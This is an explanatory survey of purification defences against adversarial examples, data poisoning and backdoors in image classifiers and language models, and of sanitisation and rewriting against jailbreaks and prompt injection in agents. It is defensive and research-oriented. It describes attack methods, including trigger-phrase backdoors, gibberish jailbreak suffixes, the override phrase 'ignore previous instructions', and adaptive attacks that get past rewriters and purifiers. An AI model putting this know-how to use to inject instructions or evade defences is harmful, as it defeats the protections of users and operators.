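# Projecting inputs onto a benign distribution as a defence against adversarial and poisoned data

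## What does it mean to project an input onto a benign distribution?

Projection onto a benign distribution is a defence for machine-learning systems against data that an attacker has tampered with. Before the system classifies, answers or trains on any input, the defender runs it through a program that changes it to resemble harmless data. Image researchers mostly call this purification. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used the word for moving a tampered image back towards the distribution of the training data. For text, the operation is usually called rewriting or sanitising.

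### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether they occur during a model's training or after it.

The attacker targets a trained model with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers have made a classifier misread real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, although a driver would still have recognised the signs.

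In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. In an early case from 2008, attackers wrote spam emails full of words that occur in legitimate mail, and a spam filter that learned from those emails then blocked legitimate mail too.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, in 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. Similarly, a language model with a backdoor can write normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then produce gibberish. Poisoning also works without a trigger. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt,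 2026) distinguishes backdoors from attacks that mix harmful samples into the training data, which make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general. Ordinary safety tests detect attacks of this second kind, but they may miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the point of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, they know little beyond its outputs, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Some papers also call an attack black-box when the attacker knows the classifier and lacks only the details of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. How a defence performs against adaptive attacks matters most because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, the field has a history of publishing defences that stronger attacks later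 break.

### Filtering, robust training and purification

A defender can reject a suspect input, train the model to withstand it, or change it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists these as the main practical approaches to adversarial examples, none of which comes with a guarantee. Methods with guarantees often need too much computation to be practical. Defenders face the same choice with poisoned training data.

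Filtering means keeping or discarding whole inputs without changing them. One early filter for training data tests each sample in turn and drops it if adding it makes the model less accurate. Every filter needs a cut-off, which discards good data if it is too strict and lets the attack through if it is too loose. Filtering out backdoors is more fundamentally difficult. Vassilev and colleagues report a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, a patch in the corner of many pictures of one class might be a trigger or a photographer's logo.

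Robust training changes the model. Its best-known form, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. It has held up better than most defences. Song and colleagues tested one such method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method raised a classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 0% to 32%, but accuracy on unmodified images fell from 92% to 87%. *NADD* (2026), a paper on image purification, notes that adversarial training also takes much longer than ordinary training and does worse against kinds of attack that were not part of it.

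Purification changes the input and leaves the model as it is. The defender can apply it to every input without deciding which ones are bad. If it works, a tampered image comes out clean and a clean image comes out nearly unchanged. The defence still depends on a judgement about what harmless data look like, which is now built into the purification program, and purifying every input does some harm to the clean ones. Song and colleagues tried to spare clean images by leaving alone any image that already looked probable enough. To set that threshold they had to know which attacks to expect, and they conceded that this version of their method was no longer independent of the attack.

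### The purifier, and projection in the strict sense

A purifier is a map *T* from the space *X* of all possible inputs to itself, which changes an input before the system uses it. It may be random, so the same input can give different outputs on different runs. To protect a deployed classifier *f*, the defender computes *f*(*T*(*x*)) instead of *f*(*x*). To protect training, the defender trains on {*T*(*x*₁), …, *T*(*x*ₙ)} instead of the original dataset {*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ}. The same purifier can be used at both stages. *PureVQ-GAN* (2025) applies its purifier to every batch of training images, and later to each image that the trained classifier receives.

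In geometry, the projection of a point onto a set is the point of the set nearest to it. If the horizontal axis of the plane represents the benign data, the projection of (4, 1) is (4, 0). A point already on the axis stays where it is, so projecting a second time changes nothing.

Now suppose that a classifier should label points left of 5 "cat" and points right of 5 "dog", and that it was trained only on points on the axis, so its labels elsewhere are right only by chance. If it labels (4, 1) "dog", an attacker can move a cat from (4, 0) to that point, but projection moves it back to (4, 0). If the classifier's boundary is also wrong, at 4.5 instead of 5, the attacker can move the cat along the axis to (4.6, 0). Projection doesn't change this point because it is already on the axis. Purification therefore removes only the part of an attack that moves the input away from the benign data.

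Every point in a plane has exactly one nearest point on a given straight line, but it can have many on a curve. For example, the centre of a circle is equally far from every point on the circle. The set of natural images is more like the curve, because the average of two photographs is seldom a plausible photograph, so an input may have more than one nearest benign image.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a procedure similar to projection to connect filtering with purification. Suppose a filter accepts a clean input *x*, the classifier behind it labels *x* correctly, and every altered version within distance ε of *x* is either rejected or labelled correctly. If an attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2 to a point that the filter rejects, the defender can search within ε/2 of that point for any input that the filter accepts. At least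 one exists, because *x* is in range. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so the classifier labels it correctly. A filter that works up to distance ε therefore yields a classifier that withstands attacks up to ε/2. Tramèr also proves the converse.

The search is far too slow to run on a real neural network, but the proof can be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 claimed results that would have implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. The equivalence also applies to purification, since a purifier followed by a classifier is itself a classifier. A defender who changes inputs does not have to decide which ones are adversarial, but the underlying problem is not much easier.

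### Why most purifiers are projections only loosely

Papers use the word "project" loosely. *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes purification as "projecting inputs back onto the manifold of clean data", where the manifold is the thin, curved region of the input space that natural data are thought to occupy. *Defense-GAN* (2018) comes closest to the geometric meaning. It trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images like those in the training set, and then searches for the generated image nearest to the input. The numerical search runs for a fixed number of steps, so even this method only estimates the projection.

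Other purifiers depart further from the definition. Many are random. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise step by step, and purifiers built on them first add random noise to the image. *FlowPure* (2025) offers both a deterministic and a random version of its purifier. Applying a purifier a second time can also change the result. *PureVQ-GAN* allows repeated passes against stronger attacks, which would be pointless with a true projection. Clean inputs can change as well. When Song and colleagues put their purifier in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier's accuracy on clean images dropped from 92% to between 85% and 88%.

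The target distribution is also an approximation. Nobody has a complete description of harmless data, so the defender has to learn the distribution from samples, which may themselves be poisoned. *PureVQ-GAN* learns from the same poisoned training set it is meant to clean, and relies on about 99% of the images being unpoisoned.

Projection has an even looser geometric meaning for text. Halloran and Bhatt give a language model harmless examples and have it rewrite each training sample, which they describe as projecting prompts into the space of benign prompts. Their theorem concerns the probability that the rewritten text is benign. It does not establish that this text is close to the original, let alone the closest benign text.

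### A benign set or a benign distribution

The target can be a benign set or a benign distribution. A benign set *B* contains every harmless input, however unusual, and a purifier aimed at it succeeds whenever *T*(*x*) lies in *B*. Halloran and Bhatt define their problem with sets, one of benign prompts and another of malicious ones. A benign distribution *p* also specifies how probable each harmless input is, so a purifier aimed at *p* should produce outputs that together have the same mix of common and rare cases as real harmless data.

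A purifier that turned every input into the same picture of a cat would meet the first aim but fail the second, because its outputs would have no variety. A purifier that ignored the input and returned a random harmless picture would meet both aims but be just as useless, so the output must also be tied to the input.

*PixelDefend* looks for the most probable image, according to a learned model, among those that differ from the input by no more than a fixed amount per colour value. An exact search is intractable, so the program approximates it by choosing the values one at a time. Song and colleagues warn that if the limit is too large, every input turns into the "mode image", the most probable image overall. Seeking high probability is therefore different from matching a distribution, though papers often describe the two in the same words.

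Probability is an imperfect guide to harm. In the same experiments, random noise of up to 8 per colour value also made images improbable, yet the undefended classifier still got 87% of them right, compared with none under the strongest deliberate attack of that size. Harmful images can also be probable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's own generator can produce, like the point that slid along the axis.

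### What a purifier has to do

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) said that an ideal purifier for images should not change how the classifier labels normal inputs, and should move adversarial inputs close enough to normal ones. More generally, a purifier has to remove what is harmful and keep what is useful. These goals conflict, because a stronger change removes more of the attack but also more of the content.

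Their own results add another requirement, that an attacker must not be able to steer the output. MagNet filters out inputs that lie far from the normal data and passes the rest through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images. This worked well against attackers who did not know the details of the defence. Attackers who did know them could treat the autoencoder and classifier as one larger classifier and attack that, and every adversarial example they made this way succeeded. Meng and Chen responded by training several autoencoders and picking one at random, which brought accuracy back up to 80% against an attacker who could not predict the choice. Six months later, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) disputed MagNet's robustness.

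How strictly a purifier must meet these demands depends on where it is used. In a deployed model, it handles each input separately, and a single failure may be enough for the attacker. The attacker can also try repeatedly, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack. A high average on inputs that were not designed to defeat the purifier is weak evidence of robust accuracy.

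In training, no single sample determines the outcome. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

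A purifier used before training can therefore miss some poisoned documents, as long as the number that still work stays low enough. The number matters, not the percentage. If a purifier missed one poisoned document in ten, and the missed documents kept their full effect, an attacker could compensate by planting 2,500 documents instead of 250, which is still less than 0.002% of the largest model's training text. Counting poisoned documents is also useful only when the harm comes from particular documents, and a dataset can do harm even if every sample in it reads as benign.

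## How do software sanitisation and prompt rewriting use the idea?

Programmers sanitised untrusted input, changing it to make it safe, long before anyone tried this with neural networks. The best-understood forms of sanitisation protect programs that read a formal language, such as HTML for web pages or SQL for database queries. An attacker can harm such a program by hiding a command in what should be plain data, such as a name or a comment.

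### Escaping, canonicalisation and allow-lists

Suppose that a blog shows its readers' comments, and an attacker submits this one:

`Nice post%3Cscript%3Esteal()%3C/script%3E`

`%3C` and `%3E` encode the characters `<` and `>`. In HTML, `<script>` marks the start of a program. If the blog decoded the comment and put it on the page unchanged, every visitor's browser would run the attacker's function `steal()`.

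The blog's first step is canonicalisation, which converts the different ways of writing an input into one standard form. Decoding the comment gives:

`Nice post<script>steal()</script>`

A check on the raw comment would have found no `<`, so canonicalisation has to come before any check. It also has to be complete, because `%253C` decodes to `%3C`, which becomes `<` after the check if a later part of the system decodes it again.

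The second step is escaping, which replaces each character that has a special meaning in the language with a code for the character itself. The blog replaces `&` with `&amp;`, then `<` with `&lt;` and `>` with `&gt;`:

`Nice post&lt;script&gt;steal()&lt;/script&gt;`

The browser now displays `<script>` as ordinary text and runs nothing. The reader sees everything the attacker wrote, so the comment loses no content.

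Escaping works for every possible comment because, in the part of a page that holds ordinary text, an HTML tag can begin only with `<`. Escaped text never contains that character, so it can't open a tag. The benign set *B* is the set of strings without a raw `<`, and *T*(*x*) lies in *B* for every input *x*. The programmer doesn't need examples of attacks or an estimate of what normal comments look like.

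The guarantee covers only the position in the grammar that the programmer wrote the escaping for. If the blog put the same comment inside a tag as an unquoted attribute value, the attacker could type a space and then a second attribute that runs code, without using `<`. Programmers therefore escape the same data differently depending on where it will appear.

Some sites permit a little formatting, such as bold text, by using an allow-list, which names what may stay and excludes everything else. A block-list, which names what to remove, fails as soon as an attacker finds something dangerous that isn't on it. Deleting forbidden text can also create more of it. If a program deletes `<script>` once from `<scr<script>ipt>`, the remaining pieces form `<script>`. A true projection changes nothing when applied again to its own output, but a second pass of this program would delete the new `<script>`.

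### Rebuilding a file from its permitted parts

Content disarm and reconstruction applies an allow-list to a whole file. A modern Word document, for example, is a ZIP archive with separate parts for text, images and macros, which are small programs that can run when someone opens the document. The disarming program parses the archive and copies the text, formatting and images into a new file. It omits all macros, including useful ones, so it doesn't have to recognise which are malicious.

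This again depends on a formal grammar, since the file format determines where a macro can be. The disarming program has no such rule for the text itself, so a letter that asks an accountant to pay a false invoice passes through unchanged. Software sanitisation leaves the human reader to deal with this kind of attack, but a language model that reads the letter may also act on it.

### Why free text has no such grammar

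Many language models now work as agents that can use tools such as email or a command line. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The injection is indirect when the text comes from an outside source, such as a web page.

A program can send a database the command and the data separately, but a language model receives both in one sequence. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that an agent passes its whole context to the model at every step, including untrusted data. English has no character that marks a sentence as an instruction. "Send the report to Anna" is an instruction if the user typed it, but data if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. A sanitiser of free text therefore has no markers or formatting to go by, as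 *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) notes in defining the task.

Developers can put delimiters around untrusted text and escape any copies inside it, which stops an attacker from forging those delimiters. But *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that use many other characters a model may also treat as delimiters. A sanitiser would have to strip all of them, including some that web addresses and file paths need. In the paper's tests, stripping lowered the attack success rate but made the models much less useful.

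Some harmful text contains no instructions, so a sanitiser that removed every instruction would leave it in place. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a research paper that praises itself as the best work in its field, leading an AI reviewer to judge it too kindly.

Programmers can still write rules for the parts of the problem that have a fixed form. *SPILLWAY* (2026) rewrites what an agent reads without calling a model. It removes forged labels that make text look like a message from the user or the system, and replaces several kinds of instruction-like text with a harmless placeholder. One of its rules matches the template that the test benchmark uses for injections, so a good score on that benchmark is only weak evidence that it stops attacks worded differently.

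Program code is an intermediate case because it has a grammar. *CodeSentinel* (2026) cleans code before a model reads it. In its strict mode it can remove comments, rename variables consistently and replace quoted text with neutral text. It then parses the result and rejects any edit that broke the syntax. Parsing can confirm that the code is still valid, but not that every misleading name has gone, because the grammar describes what the code means to a compiler, while the attack works through what the names and comments mean to a language model. To find suspicious parts, CodeSentinel relies on a detector with an average F1 score of 0.80 over six families of attack, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

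### Masking and refilling words

Without a grammar, a defender can try to learn what normal text looks like and change each input to resemble it. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) does this for text classifiers, following image purifiers that add noise and then remove it. The method makes ten copies of the input and adds noise to each by hiding random words and inserting extra gaps at random places. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then fills the gaps. The classifier scores all ten copies, and the average score determines the label.

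They tested this on IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative. The attack, TextFooler, swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. With 12 candidate replacements for each word, it cut an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.1% to 20.4%. Purification raised accuracy under attack to 81.5%, with 93.0% accuracy on unmodified reviews. With 50 candidates, accuracy under attack was 2.8% without purification and 51.0% with it. The defence helped less on short news items, raising accuracy from 19.4% to 34.9% against the 50-candidate attack.

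These results also include the effect of adversarial training, which Li and colleagues combined with the purifier. They separated the two effects in a smaller test on 100 reviews with 12 candidates. Accuracy under attack was 10% with no defence, 72% with purification alone and 86% with both. Purification alone reached only 20% when they used one refilled copy instead of several, so most of its benefit came from averaging over random copies.

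The refilled texts were also not very close to normal English. In one example, the attacker had changed "can not last forever" to "can not last endless" in a sentence about oil, and several of the purified copies kept the odd wording. The classifier still gave the right label. Li and colleagues made the attack less effective without moving the text all the way back to the benign distribution.

### Paraphrase and retokenisation

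The next defences protected chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In 2023 researchers found that a computer search could produce jailbreaks by adding a suffix of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested several simple defences against these suffixes.

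In the paraphrase defence, a second model rewords the prompt, and only the new version goes to the chatbot. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:". They expected it to preserve a natural request but not to copy gibberish exactly enough for the attack to survive. The attack success rate was the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answered. They measured it for three models with 7 billion parameters:

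| Model | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrase | Harmful request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all the effect of the suffix. It did little for Alpaca, because that model answered most harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing moves the prompt towards ordinary English but keeps its meaning, so the defence relies on the chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests. In one example, a request for a plan to hack into a secure network became a request for a strategy to breach a highly protected one, and the chatbot refused it.

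Paraphrasing also made the chatbots less useful. On a test of ordinary instructions, Vicuna's score fell by about 10% and Guanaco's by about 15%. ChatGPT occasionally answered the prompt instead of rewording it, and the chatbot that received the answer thanked the user for the information.

Retokenisation is a milder change. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokeniser builds them from single characters by merging common combinations. Jain and colleagues skipped a random 40% of the merges, so that "studying", for example, might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The characters stay the same, but the new split may break up the exact token sequence on which the suffix depends. This is the reverse of canonicalisation, which turns many encodings of a text into one, because it picks one of many encodings at random.

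Retokenisation was less effective than paraphrasing. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but it did not fall on a third model, Falcon. On Vicuna, the share of harmful requests that succeeded without an adversarial suffix rose from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggested that models learn to refuse requests in their normal tokenisation and are worse at recognising them in a different one.

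They also considered an attacker who knows the defence. To get past paraphrasing, this attacker needs an input that the paraphraser will turn into a working jailbreak. With full access to a paraphraser based on Llama 2, they found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial string. They expected this to be harder for an attacker who didn't know which paraphraser the defender used.

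### Back-translation

In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct the request from the chatbot's answer, which the attacker does not write directly. The chatbot first answers the original prompt without showing the user. A second model reads the answer and guesses what request could have led to it. If the chatbot refuses this guessed request, the system also refuses the original prompt. Otherwise the user gets the first answer. When the guess fits the answer badly, the system ignores the guess to avoid refusing harmless prompts.

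In one test, the original prompt asked the model to play a criminal mastermind planning the heist of the century. The guessed request was simply to steal from a high-value target, and the chatbot refused it. Back-translation uses this purified prompt only to decide whether to block the original, so a harmless request that passes gets the same answer it would have got without the defence.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful requests with an attack called PAIR, in which one language model keeps revising a prompt based on the target's replies. In one test, PAIR developed its prompts against the undefended chatbot, and the defence was added afterwards. In the other, PAIR received replies from the defended system, so it could adapt. The table gives attack success rates, with the second figure in each pair for the adaptive attack.

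| Chatbot | No defence | Paraphrase | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 20%, then 96% | 6%, then 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 10%, then 46% | 2%, then 6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 22%, then 36% | 12%, then 24% |

Paraphrasing gave Vicuna and Llama 2 no protection against the adaptive attack. Back-translation held up much better, especially on Llama 2, whose developers had trained it more carefully to refuse harmful requests. These results may still be too favourable to the defences, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the highest harmfulness rating on a scale of 1 to 10.

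The extra steps roughly doubled the time per answer, although stopping the second answer after 20 tokens eliminated most of the added time. Vicuna's average score for answers to harmless prompts fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10. The method can't help a chatbot that accepts harmful requests in plain language, and Wang and colleagues warned that it might also miss requests written in cipher.

### Rewriting under a security instruction

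In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a method that, unlike paraphrasing, includes an instruction to make the prompt safer. They call it dynamic prompt rewriting. A language model rewrites the user's prompt to meet set aims, including security and relevance to the task, and the agent receives only the new version.

The attacks inserted an order to use the attacker's tool into the user's prompt, sometimes after phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and succeeded if the agent used that tool. Averaged over 13 language models, the attack success rate was 78.38% without a defence, 56.87% with paraphrasing and 44.45% with security-instructed rewriting. The rate with the security instruction was still more than half the undefended rate, even though the attacks were fixed and not designed to get around the instruction.

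Results varied widely between models around these averages. On GPT-4o, rewriting raised the attack success rate from 55.50% to 60.20%. Mixtral had the lowest rate after rewriting, 8.35%, but it completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks even without an attack, so its result is weak evidence about usable agents.

Halloran and Bhatt classify both paraphrasing and dynamic prompt rewriting as closed-book rewriting, because the rewriter works only from its training and a fixed instruction. They also apply both methods to training data. When such a rewriter protects a deployed agent, it has to read the attacker's text to clean it, and because it is a language model, it may follow instructions in that text.

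Later work has not found a rewriter that solves this. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) used a language model to strip instruction-like text from an agent's tool results, but reports an adaptive attack that got past it. *NetInjectBench* (2026) cites 2025 research in which adaptive attacks bypassed several existing defences. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked agents built on 19 language models and concluded that none of the five defences they tested was robust by itself.

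### Reducing text to typed values

A defender can recover a guarantee by giving up free text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the starting point, a design with two language models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model has the tools but never reads that text. If the quarantined model finds an email address, the system stores it in a variable, which the privileged model can use without seeing its contents. This is safe but restrictive, because the privileged model cannot base any decision on the text.

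*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the quarantined model pass limited information to the privileged model. The quarantined model may return a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or a choice from a list that the developer has checked in advance. A date can pass as a choice from a list of time slots. The system enforces these types, so no sentence can reach the privileged model.

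In their shopping agent, the quarantined model turns each product review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. This allows only 11 × 11 = 121 results, or less than 7 bits of information. An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can still only choose one of these pairs, and none of them is a command. As with escaping, the guarantee depends on which outputs are possible, not on how well a model detects attacks. A long list of numbers could spell out a sentence in code, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

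They compared each protected agent with an ordinary one, using fixed injections:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

A few numbers are enough to choose a product or a meeting time, but a bug report contains much more that matters. The protected agent received only details such as the type of bug, the likely files and the line numbers, and it fixed about a third fewer bugs. The developer must also decide in advance which values a task will need, and this took considerable trial and error for the bug-fixing agent.

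Typed values can still be false. An attacker can write a review that earns a 10 for a bad product, or a bug report that points to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from prompt injection. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one dishonest review has little influence, but many could mislead it.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise between typed values and free text. For bug fixing, the model that reads the untrusted report may send the privileged model hints of at most 100 characters, and a detector screens each hint. They assume that a successful injection against a strong model needs more than 100 characters. On 232 bug reports with static injections, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent, and the attack success rate fell from 97.0% to 0%. Without hints, the agent fixed none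 of the bugs.

Hu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack that made the first model forward hints written by the attacker. It succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded, which suggests that chance played a large part. In further tests with hint limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through. They give no formal guarantee for any limit, because even a short hint is free text.

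## How do generative models purify attacked images?

Like free text, a photograph has no grammar that a purifier could check, but it is a list of numbers, so a purifier can change it in small steps and measure how far it is from the original. Most image purifiers decide which changes to make by using a generative model, which learns from example images to produce similar ones.

### The manifold assumption

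A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and edges tend to continue, which rules out nearly all combinations of values. The manifold assumption is that natural images lie on or near a curved region with far fewer dimensions than the full space.

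If the region has 100 dimensions near some image, a step in a random direction has on average only about 3% (100/3,072) of its squared length along the region, and the rest leads away from it. Attackers don't choose directions at random, but a classifier's training examples all lie near the region, so its mistakes should be easiest to find away from it.

Song and colleagues tested this with PixelCNN, a generative model that gives every image a probability. It predicts each colour value from the earlier ones, row by row, and multiplies the probabilities of the actual values to get the probability of the whole image. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, then ranked each new image among the training images by probability. If a new image came from the same distribution, every rank would be equally likely, so a rank near the bottom is evidence that it came from a different one.

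PixelCNN typically assigned adversarial images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, although it had no information about the attacks. The difference was smaller for two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The assumption that adversarial images have low probability therefore holds well for ordinary attacks, but none of the attacks tested was designed to keep the image's probability high.

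### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend uses the same PixelCNN to change the image, starting with the first colour value in the top left corner. PixelCNN gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values, and the program picks the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. On CIFAR-10 this distance was 16, so a value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. The program then moves to the next value, which PixelCNN predicts from the values already purified. This greedy procedure worked better than a standard optimiser, which usually made the image less probable.

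PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest of five attacks that shifted each colour value by up to 8. Combining it with adversarial training gave 69%. When the attacker could shift values by up to 16, accuracy with PixelDefend alone was 24%. All these attacks targeted the classifier without the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the classifier and purifier together, but failed after about ten hours of computing for 100 images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reported an attack that cut accuracy to 9%.

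*Defense-GAN* builds the thin region explicitly. Its image generator *G* is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). It trains against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The input to *G* is a short list of random numbers *z*, so the possible outputs *G*(*z*) form a region with at most as many dimensions as *z* has numbers. To purify an image *x*, the program searches for the list *z* that minimises

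‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖²

and passes the resulting *G*(*z*) to the classifier. In the main experiments it started from ten random lists and improved each in 200 steps of gradient descent, because a single search can get stuck far from the best answer.

If the generator is flexible enough and its training succeeds, the expected distance from a clean image to the nearest generated image shrinks to zero, so clean images should pass through almost unchanged. There is no matching proof that searching for the nearest generated image removes an attack. In practice, accuracy under attack rose with the number of search steps at first, then fell as the projection became exact enough to reproduce some of the adversarial noise.

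On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the defence reportedly raised one classifier's accuracy from 10.2% to 87.9% under a white-box attack that shifted each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The same defended classifier scored only 47.9% or 58.6% under black-box attacks of the same size, depending on the substitute model used to prepare them. An attacker who knows the whole system can also use a black-box attack, so 87.9% cannot be the worst-case accuracy.

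### Energy-based models and Langevin steps

An energy-based model is a network that assigns each image *x* an energy *E*(*x*), a number that is low for natural images. It defines a distribution in which *p*(*x*) is proportional to *e*^(−*E*(*x*)). Computing exact probabilities would require summing *e*^(−*E*(*x*)) over all possible images, which is infeasible, but purification requires only the gradient of log *p*(*x*), which is −∇*E*(*x*). This gradient, called the score, points in the direction that increases the image's probability fastest.

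A purifier can follow the score in Langevin steps:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − (*η*/2) ∇*E*(*x*ₖ) + √*η* · *z*ₖ

Here *η* is the step size and *z*ₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the nearest low point. Over many steps, the result approaches a random draw from the model's distribution, whereas PixelDefend searches for the single most probable image within its limit. The noise gradually erases the attack, but it also erases the original picture, so the purifier must stop while the result still resembles the input.

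Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, purified images with long runs of such steps. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, used a network that estimates the score directly. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, list CIFAR-10 accuracies for both methods. The first scored 84.1% on clean images and 54.9% under attacks with shifts of up to 8 out of 255, and the second scored 86.1% and 70.0%. The attack, BPDA+EOT, replaces the purifier's gradient with an approximation and averages over many random runs.

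### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

Nie and colleagues' own method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model. Such a model has a forward process, which gradually turns an image into noise as time *t* runs from 0 to 1, and a learned reverse process, which turns noise back into an image. DiffPure runs the forward process on the attacked image only until an intermediate time *t*\*, then runs the reverse process from there back to *t* = 0.

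The forward process can jump to *t*\* in one calculation:

*x*(*t*\*) = √*a* · *x*ₐ + √(1 − *a*) · *z*

Here *x*ₐ is the attacked image, *z* is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every colour value, and *a* is the share of signal variance that remains. The share depends on a noise rate *β*(*t*) that rises with time:

*a* = exp(−∫₀^*t*\* *β*(*s*) d*s*)

With the usual schedule, in which *β* rises from 0.1 to 20, *t*\* = 0.1 gives *a* ≈ 0.9. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 42 relative to the picture, whereas a typical CIFAR-10 attack changes each value by at most 8.

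The reverse process goes back from *t*\* to 0 in steps of length Δ = 0.001, so *t*\* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. Each step replaces the current image *x* with

*x* + ½*β*(*t*)[*x* + 2*s*(*x*, *t*)]Δ + √(*β*(*t*)Δ) · *z*

The function *s* is a neural network's estimate of the score for clean images run through the forward process to time *t*. The term with *x* alone undoes the earlier shrinking of the image, the score term makes the image more probable, and the last term adds a little new noise. At time 0, the classifier labels the result. The defender can use a published diffusion model.

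DiffPure's robustness depends on both the noise levels and the randomness. Nie and colleagues used the same diffusion model in three ways on CIFAR-10, again with shifts of up to 8. DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under attack. Langevin steps that used only the score for images without added noise kept 38.5%. A version of the reverse process without fresh noise kept 39.9%, although it was slightly more accurate than DiffPure on clean images.

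### Why noise brings clean and attacked images together

Let *p*ₜ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time *t*, and *q*ₜ the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = ∫ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) d*x*

The KL divergence KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the average strength of the evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that a sample drawn from *p* came from *p* rather than *q*. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

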